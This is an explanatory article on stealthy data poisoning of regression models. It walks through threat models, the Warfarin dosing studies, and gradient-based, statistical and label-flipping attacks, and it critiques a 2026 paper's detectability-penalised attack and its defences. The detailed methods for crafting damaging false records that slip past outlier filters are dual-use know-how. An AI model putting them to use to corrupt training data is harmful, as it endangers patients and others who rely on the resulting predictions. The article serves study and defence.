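# Stealthy data poisoning attacks on regression models and defences against them

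## What is data poisoning in regression, and why would an attacker hide it?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker inserts false or altered records into that data rather than tampering with the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Most research since then has dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Regression models, which predict numbers, have received less attention, although engineers use them to monitor aircraft engines and hedge funds use them to manage money.

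Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study an attacker who wants to do damage without anyone finding the false records. They propose a way to compute such records and a cleaning method, BayesClean, to remove them.

### A line through four flats

The simplest regression model is a straight line. Suppose a letting agent has records of four flats: 20 square metres at 400 euros a month, 40 at 600, 60 at 1,000 and 80 at 1,200. Linear regression finds the best-fitting line of the form rent = w × area + b, which here has w = 14 and b = 100. The line predicts a rent of 940 euros for the 60-square-metre flat. The tenant pays 1,000, so the residual, which is the actual rent minus the predicted rent, is 60. The four residuals are 20, −60, 60 and −20.

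The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals, here 2,000. The best-fitting line is the one with the lowest MSE on these four flats. Squaring makes an error of 600 euros count a hundred times as much as an error of 60, so a single extreme record can pull the whole line towards itself.

Real models have many inputs, or features, each with its own weight w. The number to predict is the label. A model with many features and few examples tends to fit the accidents of its data, and ridge regression restrains it with a penalty: it minimises

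MSE + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. LASSO, a close relative, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write their models as ridge regression, but the usual procedure for choosing λ gave them such small values that they set it to zero in the experiments. Their linear results are therefore results for plain least squares.

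Practitioners split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, choose settings such as λ on the validation set, and hold out the test set to estimate the error on new cases. For a data set of peer-to-peer loans, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 3,361 training, 1,008 validation and 2,353 test records. For Boston house prices, they had only 253 training records. The attacker in these studies corrupts only the training set. Researchers then measure the harm by comparing the poisoned model, on clean test data, with a clean model trained on the unpoisoned data.

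An attacker now adds a fifth flat to the agent's records, listed as 80 square metres for 400 euros. One record in five is false, so the poison share (ε) is 20%. The slope of the refitted line drops from 14 to about 6.8, and the MSE on the four genuine flats rises from 2,000 to roughly 42,700.

### What the attacker can change, know and want

A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. In regression, the attacker may control only the labels (the rents), only the features (the areas), or both. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume both, which is the most general case. Control over only the features is realistic when someone else does the labelling. In NIST's example of malware detection, attackers can submit files to a shared database, but the labels come from antivirus tools.

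Regression labels are continuous, so an attacker can choose how far to change them. They can change a rent by 30 euros or by 300, whereas someone tampering with a spam filter's labels can only switch a message from one category to the other. The attacker still has to keep the values plausible. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) gives the example of a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius, which would raise suspicion at once.

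Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, say this is often unrealistic but useful as a worst case for testing defences. A black-box attacker knows less and typically works from a substitute data set from the same domain. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, computed false points on substitute data and used them against models trained on other records. On medical data, these points did slightly more damage than points computed on the real training set. On house prices, the substitute points produced about half as much error as the others with ridge regression, but nearly twice as much with LASSO. Keeping the training data secret is therefore an unreliable protection. Müller and colleagues assume an attacker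 who does not even know what kind of regression the victim uses.

The attacker in the 2026 paper knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose not to build an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence in use, because they thought existing defences differ too much in their assumptions for a tailored attack to show anything general. A failure in their tests therefore reveals a serious weakness in a defence, since the attack wasn't designed to beat it, but a defence that passes may still fail against an adaptive attack.

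An availability attack (Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate) raises the error on all predictions, until the model is useless or harmful. A targeted attack tries to spoil predictions for chosen cases and leave the others intact. This is hard with a linear model, because all predictions come from the same few weights, so changing the prediction for one flat also changes it for similar flats. An attacker may also want the errors to go in one direction, for example so that every rent is overestimated. The 2026 paper, like most earlier work on regression, studies the simplest goal, which is to increase error anywhere and in either direction. Backdoor attacks teach a model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. Gulyás (2025), in *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, showed that they work on regression too, in networks that estimate the angle of a head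 from a photograph.

### The Warfarin study

The best-known example of the harm that poisoning could do involves Warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much causes bleeding, too little allows clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. According to *Revisiting Warfarin Dosing Using Machine Learning Techniques*, the drug is the leading cause of drug-related hospital admissions among older adults in the United States. Regression is well suited to predicting the dose from a patient's age, genes and other medication, and an international consortium has assembled data for this purpose on more than 5,700 patients from 22 research groups in 11 countries (*Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*). False records could enter the data through any of these groups.

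Jagielski and colleagues sampled 1,400 patient records, created the most damaging fake records they could, and compared the models' predicted doses before and after poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the median change in predicted dose was about 151% for ridge regression and 139% for LASSO.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
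| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

Jagielski and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as averages, but their table lists quantiles, so they are better read as thresholds. The median dose before the attack was 30 milligrams a week, and a rise of 139% would make it about 72. Any change of more than 100% that still gives a valid dose is an overdose, because a fall that large would make the dose negative. At a poison share of 8%, the median change was still 75%.

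The numbers in the table come from an attack on an undefended model. The false patients' values had to stay within the range found in the data, but the records did not otherwise have to resemble real ones, and nobody screened them before training. Jagielski and colleagues also tested their own defence, trimming, which fits a model, discards the points with the largest residuals and fits again. It brought the error back to within about 1% of the clean model's.

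Müller and colleagues ran a second Warfarin study with far less poisoned data. They counted 59 contributors to the dataset, each supplying 1.7% of it on average, and added 2% false records, about what one participant could supply. Across seven kinds of model, the median prediction error rose by 29%, and the rate of acceptable doses (those within 20% of the correct one) fell by 21%. They suggest that a malicious caregiver, a company trying to hurt a rival's reputation, or a speculator betting against a share price might want to carry out such an attack.

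Their attack was crude, though. It took real patients' records and moved the dose to the far end of the allowed range. One of the seven models was Huber regression, a robust method from the 1960s that gives large residuals less weight, and its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Points this extreme do a lot of harm to a model with no protection against outliers, but even basic protection prevents most of it.

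### Why the false points have to survive

Poisoned records do no damage until somebody trains a model on them and puts it to use, which may be months after the attacker inserts them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues base their case for hiding the poison on this delay, since a defender who discovers it in time can throw away the training set, and then even the most destructive points have no effect. An attacker who floods a website with traffic has less need to hide, because the damage is immediate and it hardly matters if the victim notices.

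In the letting agent's records, a poisoned flat that is harder to spot also does less damage. On the clean model, the 80-square-metre flat at 400 euros has a residual of −820, while no genuine flat misses the line by more than 60. Anyone who plots the data will see it. If the attacker enters the flat at 1,100 euros instead, the rent is low but believable. The residual is −120, and the MSE on the genuine flats rises only from 2,000 to about 2,870. Three such flats bring it to about 4,360. That is still a tenth of what the single 400-euro record did, but the three have a chance of staying in the data until the model is trained. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues expect attackers to prefer many small distortions to a few large ones for this reason, whenever extra points are easy to add.

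A defender can also detect poisoning from the model's performance. NIST notes that availability attacks are usually detectable through standard performance metrics because they degrade the model so much. The stealthy attack in the 2026 paper does not hide this effect. The attacker tries to make the poisoned points look innocent while raising the model's error as much as that constraint allows, so a defender with clean test data and a good idea of what error to expect could notice a problem without finding any false records. Many defenders have neither. The first model for a new task has no earlier score for comparison, and a moderate rise in error looks much like the effect of noisy data.

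### How large a poison share is realistic?

Attacks that rely on small distortions need many poisoned points, so the threat they pose depends on how much of a training set one attacker can plausibly control. The 2026 paper differs from the papers before it on this question. Jagielski and colleagues stopped at a poisoning rate of 20% and observed that earlier work had rarely gone higher. They argued that in crowdsourcing or network monitoring, an attacker can reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants or the traffic, and that above 20%, learning an accurate model may be impossible. The second reason concerns what a defender can hope to achieve and does not limit what an attacker can do.

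Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test attacks that poison up to 45% of the training data. They argue that an attacker could reach such a high share because much training data now comes from sensors and other connected devices, which an organisation typically buys from a few suppliers. Identical devices have identical vulnerabilities, so an attacker who has worked out how to compromise one can compromise hundreds with almost no extra effort.

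There is little evidence from practice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 71.6% reported that outsiders had no access to their training data. Attackers could also alter training data indirectly, through public sources. About 30% of respondents used no public data, a fifth drew less than a tenth of their training data from it, and a sizeable group relied on it heavily. The least common range was between 10% and 30%, which 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey had assumed. But the public part of a data set is only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter this way, since no single attacker controls all of it. The questions also did not cover hijacked sensors, so the survey does not test the hardware argument.

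*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) compares stealthy malicious contributors to training data with bots on Twitter, which are estimated to make up 5% to 15% of users. If such contributors are about as common, as they might be, contamination would be well above a fraction of a percent. However, the share of malicious accounts is not the same as the share of poisoned training records, and even 15% is below Jagielski's 20%.

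How much of the data an attacker could control depends largely on who supplies it. In a factory where one manufacturer made every temperature sensor, a single flaw could plausibly give an attacker control of 40% of the readings. In the Warfarin consortium, about a dozen average contributors would have to act together to control 20% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite no recorded incident to support the high shares, and three of their four data sets describe loans, heart-disease patients and houses, which seem unlikely to come from a fleet of identical devices.

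## How does an attacker find the most damaging points?

The letting agent's records have only one feature, so anyone who plots them can see that a large flat at a low rent would drag the line down. The most damaging points are harder to find in real data sets. Each record in the loan data set that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poison has 88 features and a label, and the attack works on 252 false records at a time, so the attacker has to choose 22,428 numbers together.

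### A problem with two levels

The victim picks the weights that best fit the training data, false records included. The attacker picks the false records that make those weights as bad as possible for clean data. Researchers write this as a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation problem inside another:

choose false points P, within the allowed range, to maximise L(validation data, ŵ),

where ŵ is the w that minimises L(genuine training data + P, w).

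L is the model's loss, which in regression is the MSE plus any penalty on the weights. The clean validation data represent the cases the model will be used on later. An attacker who wanted to spoil the predictions for particular cases would use those cases instead. The stealthy attack of 2026 adds a term for detectability risk (R) to the upper line, but the attacks described here maximise only damage.

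The attacker can change ŵ only indirectly, by moving a false record, letting the model train again and seeing what happened to the error. Each trial requires a training run, which rules out trying combinations of 22,428 numbers. Fitting a linear model is easy because its loss has a single valley, but the attacker's objective can have many separate peaks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in reasonable time. In practice, attackers start from a guess and climb to a nearby peak. The damage these attacks cause is therefore only a lower limit on what the best possible points could do, although the literature often calls them "optimal".

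A careful victim also chooses the penalty strength λ. According to *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, attacks that ignore this choice can overstate the attacker's power, because a victim who tunes λ on clean validation data may undo part of the damage. The 2026 experiments fix λ at zero, so their victims cannot tune it.

### Climbing towards more damage

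Suppose the attacker can enter areas from 20 to 80 square metres and rents from 400 to 1,200 euros. They start with a copy of the 60-square-metre flat and mirror its rent within the range, from 1,000 to 600. After they refit the line with this record, the MSE on the four genuine flats is about 7,130. One more square metre would raise it by roughly 530, and one euro less rent would raise it by 30. These rates of change form the gradient. The attacker moves the record in the direction that raises the error, refits the line, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The record ends up at 80 square metres and 400 euros, where the MSE is about 42,700.

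An attacker with only two numbers to choose can find the gradient by changing each one slightly and refitting the model each time. In the loan attack, this method would need 22,428 refits for every step. Calculus provides a faster method, because the effect of a false record on the damage equals the record's effect on the trained weights multiplied by the weights' effect on the damage. The second effect is easy to compute. To find the first, the attacker has to work out how the trained weights would change if one training record changed slightly, and there are two established ways to do this.

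### Differentiating the optimality conditions

An even simpler model predicts the same rent w for every flat. Training it on five records, one of them false, sets w to their average rent. The optimality condition is that the gradient of the loss is zero, which here means that w minus the average equals zero. If the false rent rises by one euro, the average rises by 20 cents, so w must also rise by 20 cents to meet the condition. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of changing the false record without retraining the model.

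The same reasoning works with many weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must stay at zero while the false record x moves, and this gives

effect of x on ŵ = −(change in the loss gradient as x moves) × H⁻¹.

H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives with a row and a column for each weight. It describes how sharply the loss curves. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small disturbance moves the weights a long way. In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the means and covariances of the features and on the penalty, so Jagielski and colleagues could write the whole gradient as a formula. They took the approach from earlier attacks on classifiers.

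Inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, and storing it takes memory proportional to the square. For the loan model, with 88 weights and an intercept, the Hessian has 7,921 entries, which a computer can handle easily. For a neural network with a million weights, it would have a trillion. The attacker can avoid the inversion by solving a single system of linear equations with a technique called conjugate gradients, which works without building the full matrix. But the optimality condition holds only once training has finished. If the victim's model is still some way from its best weights, the formula gives the wrong gradient, and training a large network close enough to those weights at every step of the attack would take too long.

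### Running the training backwards

Reverse-mode differentiation does not need the optimality condition. Most models train by gradient descent, repeating a simple update:

new w = old w − η × (gradient of the loss at old w),

where η is the step size. After T updates, the final weights are the result of T known formulas, each of which involves the false records. The attacker trains for T steps and then goes through the updates in reverse order, adding up how much each one contributed.

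In the one-rent model with η = 0.1, each update moves w a tenth of the way towards the average. Raising the false rent by one euro raises the average by 20 cents, so the last update adds 2 cents to w. The update before it also added 2 cents, but the last update shrank that contribution by a tenth, to 1.8 cents. Adding up the contributions from 30 updates in this way gives 19.2 cents, close to the 20 cents from the optimality condition.

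When the model has many weights, the backward pass keeps two running totals, which track how sensitive the damage is to the weights at the current step and to each value in the false records. Each step back needs only the product of the Hessian and a single list of numbers, which standard software can compute without building the Hessian itself. The running time grows with T times the number of weights, however many false records there are. Forward-mode differentiation computes the same effects while the model trains, but its running time also grows with the number of values the attacker is choosing, which would mean roughly 22,000 times as much work for the loan attack.

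In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) applied this method, which other researchers had used to tune models' settings, to data poisoning. To avoid storing the weights from every training step, as a plain backward pass must, they reconstructed them by reversing each update. They attacked classifiers, including neural networks. On a spam-filtering task with 100 training emails, controlling 15% of the training data raised the error of linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to as much as 25%.

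Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the reverse-mode method for regression, both for linear models and for networks with two hidden layers. Their attack goes through the following steps on the loan data:

1. Copy 252 genuine records at random and put the copies in place of 252 others. This is 7.5% of the training set.
2. Train the model for 30 steps, run the updates backwards and move all 252 false records along the gradient.
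3. Repeat the second step 120 times, then freeze the batch.
4. Start on the next batch, up to a poison share (ε) of 45%.

Two details of this procedure help the attacker. First, the false records replace genuine ones, although the paper's threat model describes them as additions. At a share of 45%, the victim therefore also loses 1,512 of its 3,361 genuine records. Second, the victim's model trains for the same number of steps as the attacker's, at the same step size. The linear models all start with weights of zero, so for them the attacker's shortened training run is identical to the victim's. A victim who trained for longer could end up with different weights, but the published settings include only one training length for each data set and model.

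### Staying inside the allowed range

A gradient step can take a record out of the permitted range. The attacker then projects it back, which in these attacks means clipping. For example, if a step would lower a rent to 350 euros and the minimum is 400, the attacker sets it to 400.

Without limits on the values an attacker can insert, there would be no most damaging point. In least squares, the damage from a single false record grows with the square of its distance from the clean line, so a rent of minus two million euros is always worse than a rent of minus one million. The results of an attack therefore depend heavily on the range researchers allow. Jagielski and colleagues scale all features and labels to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker use the whole interval.

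Clipping also treats each value separately. Data sets usually encode a category, such as a house's district, as a row of 0s with a single 1. Clipping alone would allow a record with 0.6 for one district and 0.7 for another. A simple validity check would catch such a record regardless of the house's price.

### What the most damaging points look like

For one false record added to a least-squares fit, a short formula gives the damage exactly:

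rise in MSE on the genuine records = (r² / n) × h / (1 + h)².

Here r is the false record's residual on the clean model, n is the number of genuine records, and the leverage h measures how unusual the false record's features are. The last factor in the formula grows with h as long as h is below 1, as it is for every flat in the allowed range. For the letting agent's flats, h is 0.25 at the average area of 50 square metres and rises to 0.7 at 20 or 80 square metres. A false rent 400 euros off the line therefore raises the MSE by 6,400 for a flat of 50 square metres and by about 9,700 for one of 80.

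The worst points therefore lie far from the clean line and at the edges of the feature range, or at the corners of the permitted region when there are many features. Jagielski and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their gradients, which move a false label further from the original line at every step.

The formula also shows why an attacker benefits from choosing the labels as well as the features. Attacks on classifiers usually switch a record's class at the start and then change only its features. If the letting agent's attacker did this, keeping the mirrored rent of 600 euros and moving only the area, the MSE would reach only about 25,300, compared with 42,700 when both are moved. Setting the rent to 400 euros at the start and then moving only the area could achieve the same result, since the best label is nearly always at one end of the range.

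### The optimisation attack of 2018

Mei and Zhu (2015) used machine teaching, the study of which training examples lead a learner to a chosen result, to poison several kinds of model, including linear regression. Jagielski and colleagues (2018) made the first broad comparison of attacks on linear regression, though they described their work as the first on poisoning it. They adapted Xiao and colleagues' attack on classifiers as a baseline and varied three things: the starting label (mirrored within the range or moved to the far end), whether the label could change during the search, and whether the attacker maximised the error on the genuine training records or on separate validation data.

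Their best attack raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model, and to as much as 6.83 times what the baseline achieved. The second figure comes from LASSO on house prices:

| Starting label | What the attack changes | Error it maximises | MSE at ε = 12% | MSE at ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored (baseline) | Features | Training | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Far end | Features | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 |
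| Mirrored | Features and label | Training | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Far end | Features and label | Training | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Mirrored | Features and label | Validation | 0.369 | 0.369 |

The table does not support Jagielski and colleagues' claim that much of the improvement comes from optimising the labels. At a share of 20%, letting the label change made almost no difference as long as the attacker maximised training error. Starting the label at the far end tripled the damage, and switching to validation error multiplied it by seven. The factor of 6.83 compares the last row with the first, which differ in both the label and the objective. On the loan data, the best attack on ridge regression did not optimise the labels at all. Extreme labels clearly matter, as the formula predicts, but the attacker can set them at the start.

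The choice of objective may have mattered so much on the house-price data because the model had 275 features and fewer than 500 training records, so it could probably fit many genuine and false records at the same time. The error on the training records would then understate the damage to new predictions. On the loan data, which had 89 features, switching to validation error added only 17.5% for LASSO.

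A ratio such as the factor of 155.7 is largest when the clean model is very accurate. The loan data fit a straight line poorly even before poisoning, and all the attacks made less difference there. An MSE of 0.369 is also very large in absolute terms for labels between 0 and 1, because a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an MSE of at most 0.25.

### A faster statistical attack

The optimisation attack took about 408 seconds for LASSO on house prices. Jagielski and colleagues also built a faster attack, StatP, which takes about a tenth of a second. It draws random points from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the training data and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. It then queries the victim's model at each point and sets the label to the extreme opposite the prediction. The attacker needs only rough statistics about the data and a way to query the model, not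 the training records or knowledge of the regression type.

StatP usually did less damage than the gradient search, but it did 11% more for LASSO on the loan data and about the same for ridge regression on the loan and Warfarin data. StatP places points at random corners, so it should not beat a true optimum. In at least one case, then, the gradient search had stopped at a local maximum well below the highest one.

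The points initially follow a distribution like that of the real data, but the rounding moves all their values to extremes. A defence that rejects extreme values can therefore easily filter them out.

### Nopt and the problem of keeping score

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, changed the attacker's objective. Their attack, Nopt, maximises

E = | L(all training data, false points included) / L(genuine data) − N / n |,

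where L is now the sum of squared residuals, N is the total number of records and n the number of genuine ones. If the false points follow the same pattern as the real data, both ratios grow together and E is close to zero. It grows as the false points move away from the line. The 2018 attack already retrained the model on all the false points chosen so far. The difference is that Nopt also counts those points' own residuals as damage.

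Wen and colleagues report that, at a poison share of 20%, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack in all 16 combinations of four data sets and four types of regression. For ordinary least squares on bike-hire data, the MSE was 0.16 with Nopt and 0.04 with the 2018 attack. For ridge regression on the Warfarin data, it was 0.145 with Nopt and 0.134 with the 2018 attack.

These results do not show that Nopt makes predictions worse. Wen and colleagues describe their measure as the MSE over the training set, which includes the poisoned points. That MSE can rise without any harm to the model. Suppose an attacker adds two false flats of 50 square metres to the letting agent's records, one at 400 euros and one at 1,200. Their effects on the line cancel out, so it does not move and the MSE on the genuine flats stays at 2,000. The MSE over all six records rises to about 54,700. Nopt maximises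 very nearly the same quantity that is used to compare the two attacks, while the 2018 attack is designed to increase the error on clean data. A fair test would have measured the error on clean test records for both attacks.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. One table lists errors for ordinary least squares, ridge regression and LASSO, all at a share of 20%. Another lists the same figures for LASSO alone, at shares of 4%, 12% and 20%. At least one of the tables must be mislabelled.

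### Flipping labels without a gradient

Müller and colleagues ran an attack called Flip on the Warfarin data. It needs neither a gradient nor access to the victim's model. The attacker copies the records whose labels are closest to either end of the allowed range, then changes each copy's label to the opposite end.

Müller and colleagues tested it on 26 data sets and seven types of regression. With four false records for every hundred genuine ones, a poison share of 3.8%, the MSE of most models doubled. The clean models typically had an MSE of about 0.003 on labels scaled from 0 to 1, so even the doubled error was small. Huber regression again held up better, as did support vector regression, which is also designed to resist outliers.

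Flip was also designed for models that StatP could not damage. A neural network can fit false points in a corner of the feature space that has no genuine data and still predict well where the genuine data lie. With ten StatP records for every hundred genuine ones (9.1% of the training data), a network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Flip puts its false labels on realistic features, where they contradict nearby genuine records, and the network cannot fit both.

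With the letting agent's four flats, Flip would choose either the cheapest or the most expensive. It would change the cheapest to 20 square metres for 1,200 euros, or the most expensive to 80 square metres for 400 euros. Either record does as much damage as a single record can within the allowed range, and the attacker doesn't need to fit a line to find it.

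## How does an attacker trade damage for stealth?

An attacker who cares only about damage pushes every false record to the edge of the allowed range, where its residual makes it easy to detect. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) showed for classifiers that points computed without regard to detection differ so much from genuine data that a filter can remove them before training. An attacker who expects a filter has to accept less damage per point. Whether the attack is still worthwhile depends on how many points the attacker can add, and the letting agent example, with only four flats, is too small to show this.

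Carnerero-Cano and colleagues illustrate their attack on artificial data. Each genuine point has one feature, x, drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, and a label y = 0.8x plus random noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.2. The clean model is the line y = 0.8x. Its MSE is σ², or 1.44, because its only error comes from the noise.

### A few gross outliers or many mild ones

Suppose the attacker puts half the false points at x = 5 and half at x = −5, where they have the most leverage. Each false label lies a distance r from the clean line, in the direction of zero, so both groups flatten the line. The clean line predicts 4 at x = 5 and −4 at x = −5, so the false labels are 4 − r and −4 + r.

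The arrangement is symmetrical, so the fitted line still passes through the origin, and its slope is the average of xy divided by the average of x². In a large training set with a poison share of ε, the slope therefore falls by

5εr / ((1 − ε) × 25/3 + 25ε).

The average of x² is 25/3 for the genuine points and 25 for the false ones. The MSE on clean data rises by 25/3 times the square of the fall in slope.

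| Poison share (ε) | Distance from the clean line (r) | Fitted slope | Rise in clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 10 | −0.06 | 6.12 |
| 40% | 1.2 (σ) | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 2.4 (2σ) | 0.48 | 0.85 |

With 20% gross outliers, the line slopes slightly the wrong way and predicts worse than a model that always outputs zero. But a point at r = 10 is more than eight standard deviations from the line, much farther than any genuine point. A check on the range of the labels would not catch such a point at x = 5, because its label of −6 is normal for points near x = −5.

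The false points in the last row are only 2σ from the line, and about one genuine point in 22 lies farther out. These false points do more damage than the 5% of gross outliers, but the attacker needs eight times as many. When false points are only σ from the line, a distance that about a third of the genuine points exceed, even a 40% share of false points raises the MSE by only 15%.

To raise the MSE by 0.62, an attacker with 5% of the data needs a distance of r = 10. The required distance falls to 5.5 with 10% of the data, 3.2 with 20% and 2.0 with 40%. Successive doublings of the share therefore reduce it by about 45%, 42% and 36%. The reductions shrink because the false points at the ends also hold the line in place, so further points move it less. For any given share, gross outliers do more damage if nobody removes them.

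### Hard limits and soft penalties

An attacker can build stealth into the search for damaging points with a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint is a rule that every solution must obey, such as "no residual above 2σ". A soft constraint allows violations but subtracts a penalty that usually grows with the size of the violation.

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a single formula for both:

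damage − φ × Λ,

where Λ measures how much of an outlier the false point is and φ is its weight. In the hard version, Λ is zero as long as the point stays within a chosen distance of its nearest genuine neighbour, and infinite beyond that. Their victim was LASSO, which they used to sort records into two classes. They first computed two false points for damage alone and hid them among 40 genuine records. On each of three data sets, at least one of four outlier detectors ranked the false points as the most suspicious. When the attacker had to stay within a distance of 1, the false points mostly ranked lower.

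In a test on artificial data with one false point for every 50 genuine ones, the attack cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when there was no screening. With a distance filter, accuracy fell only to about 94%, whether the filter's threshold was 1, 3 or 5. The attack did the most harm when the false point was just inside the threshold, and none once the point had crossed it. An attacker with a hard limit therefore needs a good guess at the defender's threshold.

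Frederickson and colleagues also tried a soft version, in which the penalty grew with the distance from the false point to its k-th nearest neighbour. The penalty's slope can jump when the false point moves and a different record becomes the k-th nearest. The search often got stuck at a poor local maximum, so they left this version out of their experiments.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose a soft constraint for regression. They argue that the attacker may not know which defence the victim uses, and that even a defence with a known threshold can reject points in a region too complicated to write down. Some attacks with hard constraints built around a particular defence are also too expensive to compute. Their attacker maximises

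αL − (1 − α)R,

where L is the poisoned model's loss on clean validation data, R is the detectability risk and α is the effectiveness weight. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the risk and the attack reduces to the older kind. At α = 0 only the risk counts. The attacker finds the points with the same gradient method as before, since both terms are smooth functions of the false records.

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses α the other way round. The attack trains one network to generate false points, a second to tell them from genuine ones, and a classifier to serve as the victim. The weight on fooling the second network is α, so a high α means stealth. In a test on two overlapping clouds of artificial points, the false points had the same distribution as the genuine points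 of their class when α was 1. With α = 0.2 they had moved towards the other class but would still mostly have passed for genuine, and with α = 0 they lay far from the region where the two clouds overlap.

### Why a penalty on large residuals is not enough

A defender can judge a point by its distance from other data, as Frederickson's filter does, or by how badly a model fits it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues base R on the model because the leading defences for regression discard points with large losses or large gradients. The obvious choice for R is the loss of the false points on the clean model. The paper defines loss as half the MSE, so a single point's loss is r²/2.

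They rejected this option on the grounds that it and the attacker's goal are "redundant, as both favor points close to the regression hyperplane" (the regression line, when there is only one feature). As worded, this is puzzling, because the attacker wants to maximise the damage, and damage favours points far from the line. But the two functions are redundant in another sense, which the running example brings out. At a poison share of 20%, the loss on clean data is 0.72 + 0.0306r². With the simple penalty, the attacker maximises

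α × (0.72 + 0.0306r²) − (1 − α) × r²/2.

Both the gain and the penalty are proportional to r². When α is above 0.942, the gain is larger at every distance and the attacker places the points all the way out at r = 10, but below that threshold the penalty is larger and the attacker places them on the clean line, where they do no damage. No value of α gives a compromise, and multiplying either term by a constant would only change the threshold.

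Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, which the 2026 paper cites for its method, warn that a weighted sum of goals can miss whole ranges of possible compromises, and that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced solutions. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weights on two artificial trade-off curves. The weights selected intermediate compromises on the curve that bent towards the ideal outcome, but only the two ends of the curve that bulged away from it. The simple penalty gives a straight line, which is the borderline case. α can produce a range of attacks only if the risk rises faster than the damage as a point moves outwards.

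### A risk measured from two shifted lines

The function that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues settled on does this. They take the clean line and make two copies of it, one shifted up by σ and one shifted down by σ. In practice σ is the standard error of the clean model's residuals. They then compute the loss of the false points on each copy and multiply:

R = (loss on the upper line) × (loss on the lower line).

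A single point with residual r lies r − σ from one copy and r + σ from the other. Its two losses are (r − σ)²/2 and (r + σ)²/2, and their product is

R = (r² − σ²)² / 4.

| Distance from the clean line (r) | R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 1.2 (σ) | 0 |
| 1.7 (1.41σ) | 0.52 |
| 2.4 (2σ) | 4.7 |
| 3.6 (3σ) | 33 |
| 10 | 2,429 |

The formula for R makes the risk zero exactly at the edges of the band and positive in the middle, which is the opposite of the paper's claim that R penalises points near the bounds of a "confidence interval". A point on the clean line scores as badly as one 1.7 away from it. An attacker with α = 0 would therefore leave a false point at a distance of σ, where it still does some damage.

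This fits Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' stated aim of finding attacks that lie neither in the corners of the allowed range nor on the regression line. It also makes some sense as a disguise, because a genuine point typically misses the line by about σ, and a large group of points lying exactly on it would look odd. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024), the doctoral thesis behind the work, reports a theoretical justification for the objective, while the paper explains it only in words.

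With this R, the attacker in the running example has a best distance for every α. At a poison share of 20% it is

r² = σ² + 0.0612 × α / (1 − α),

up to the limit of r = 10. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point moves outwards from the edge of the band without a jump.

### Points on both sides of the line

The algebra changes when the attacker optimises many points together, because each of the two losses is an average over the whole batch. If two false points are both on the upper edge of the band, their loss on the upper line is zero, so R is zero too. If one of them moves to the lower edge, one point fits each shifted line perfectly and the other is 2σ away, which gives an average loss of σ² on each line. The product is then σ⁴, or 2.07, compared with 0.52 for two points on the clean line.

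As the formula stands, a batch split evenly between the two edges looks four times as suspicious as one lying exactly on the line. A batch that has to stay balanced therefore has the lowest risk on the line, which is one of the places the design was meant to avoid. No defence based on the size of each residual would make this distinction, since all the points at the edges have residuals of the same size.

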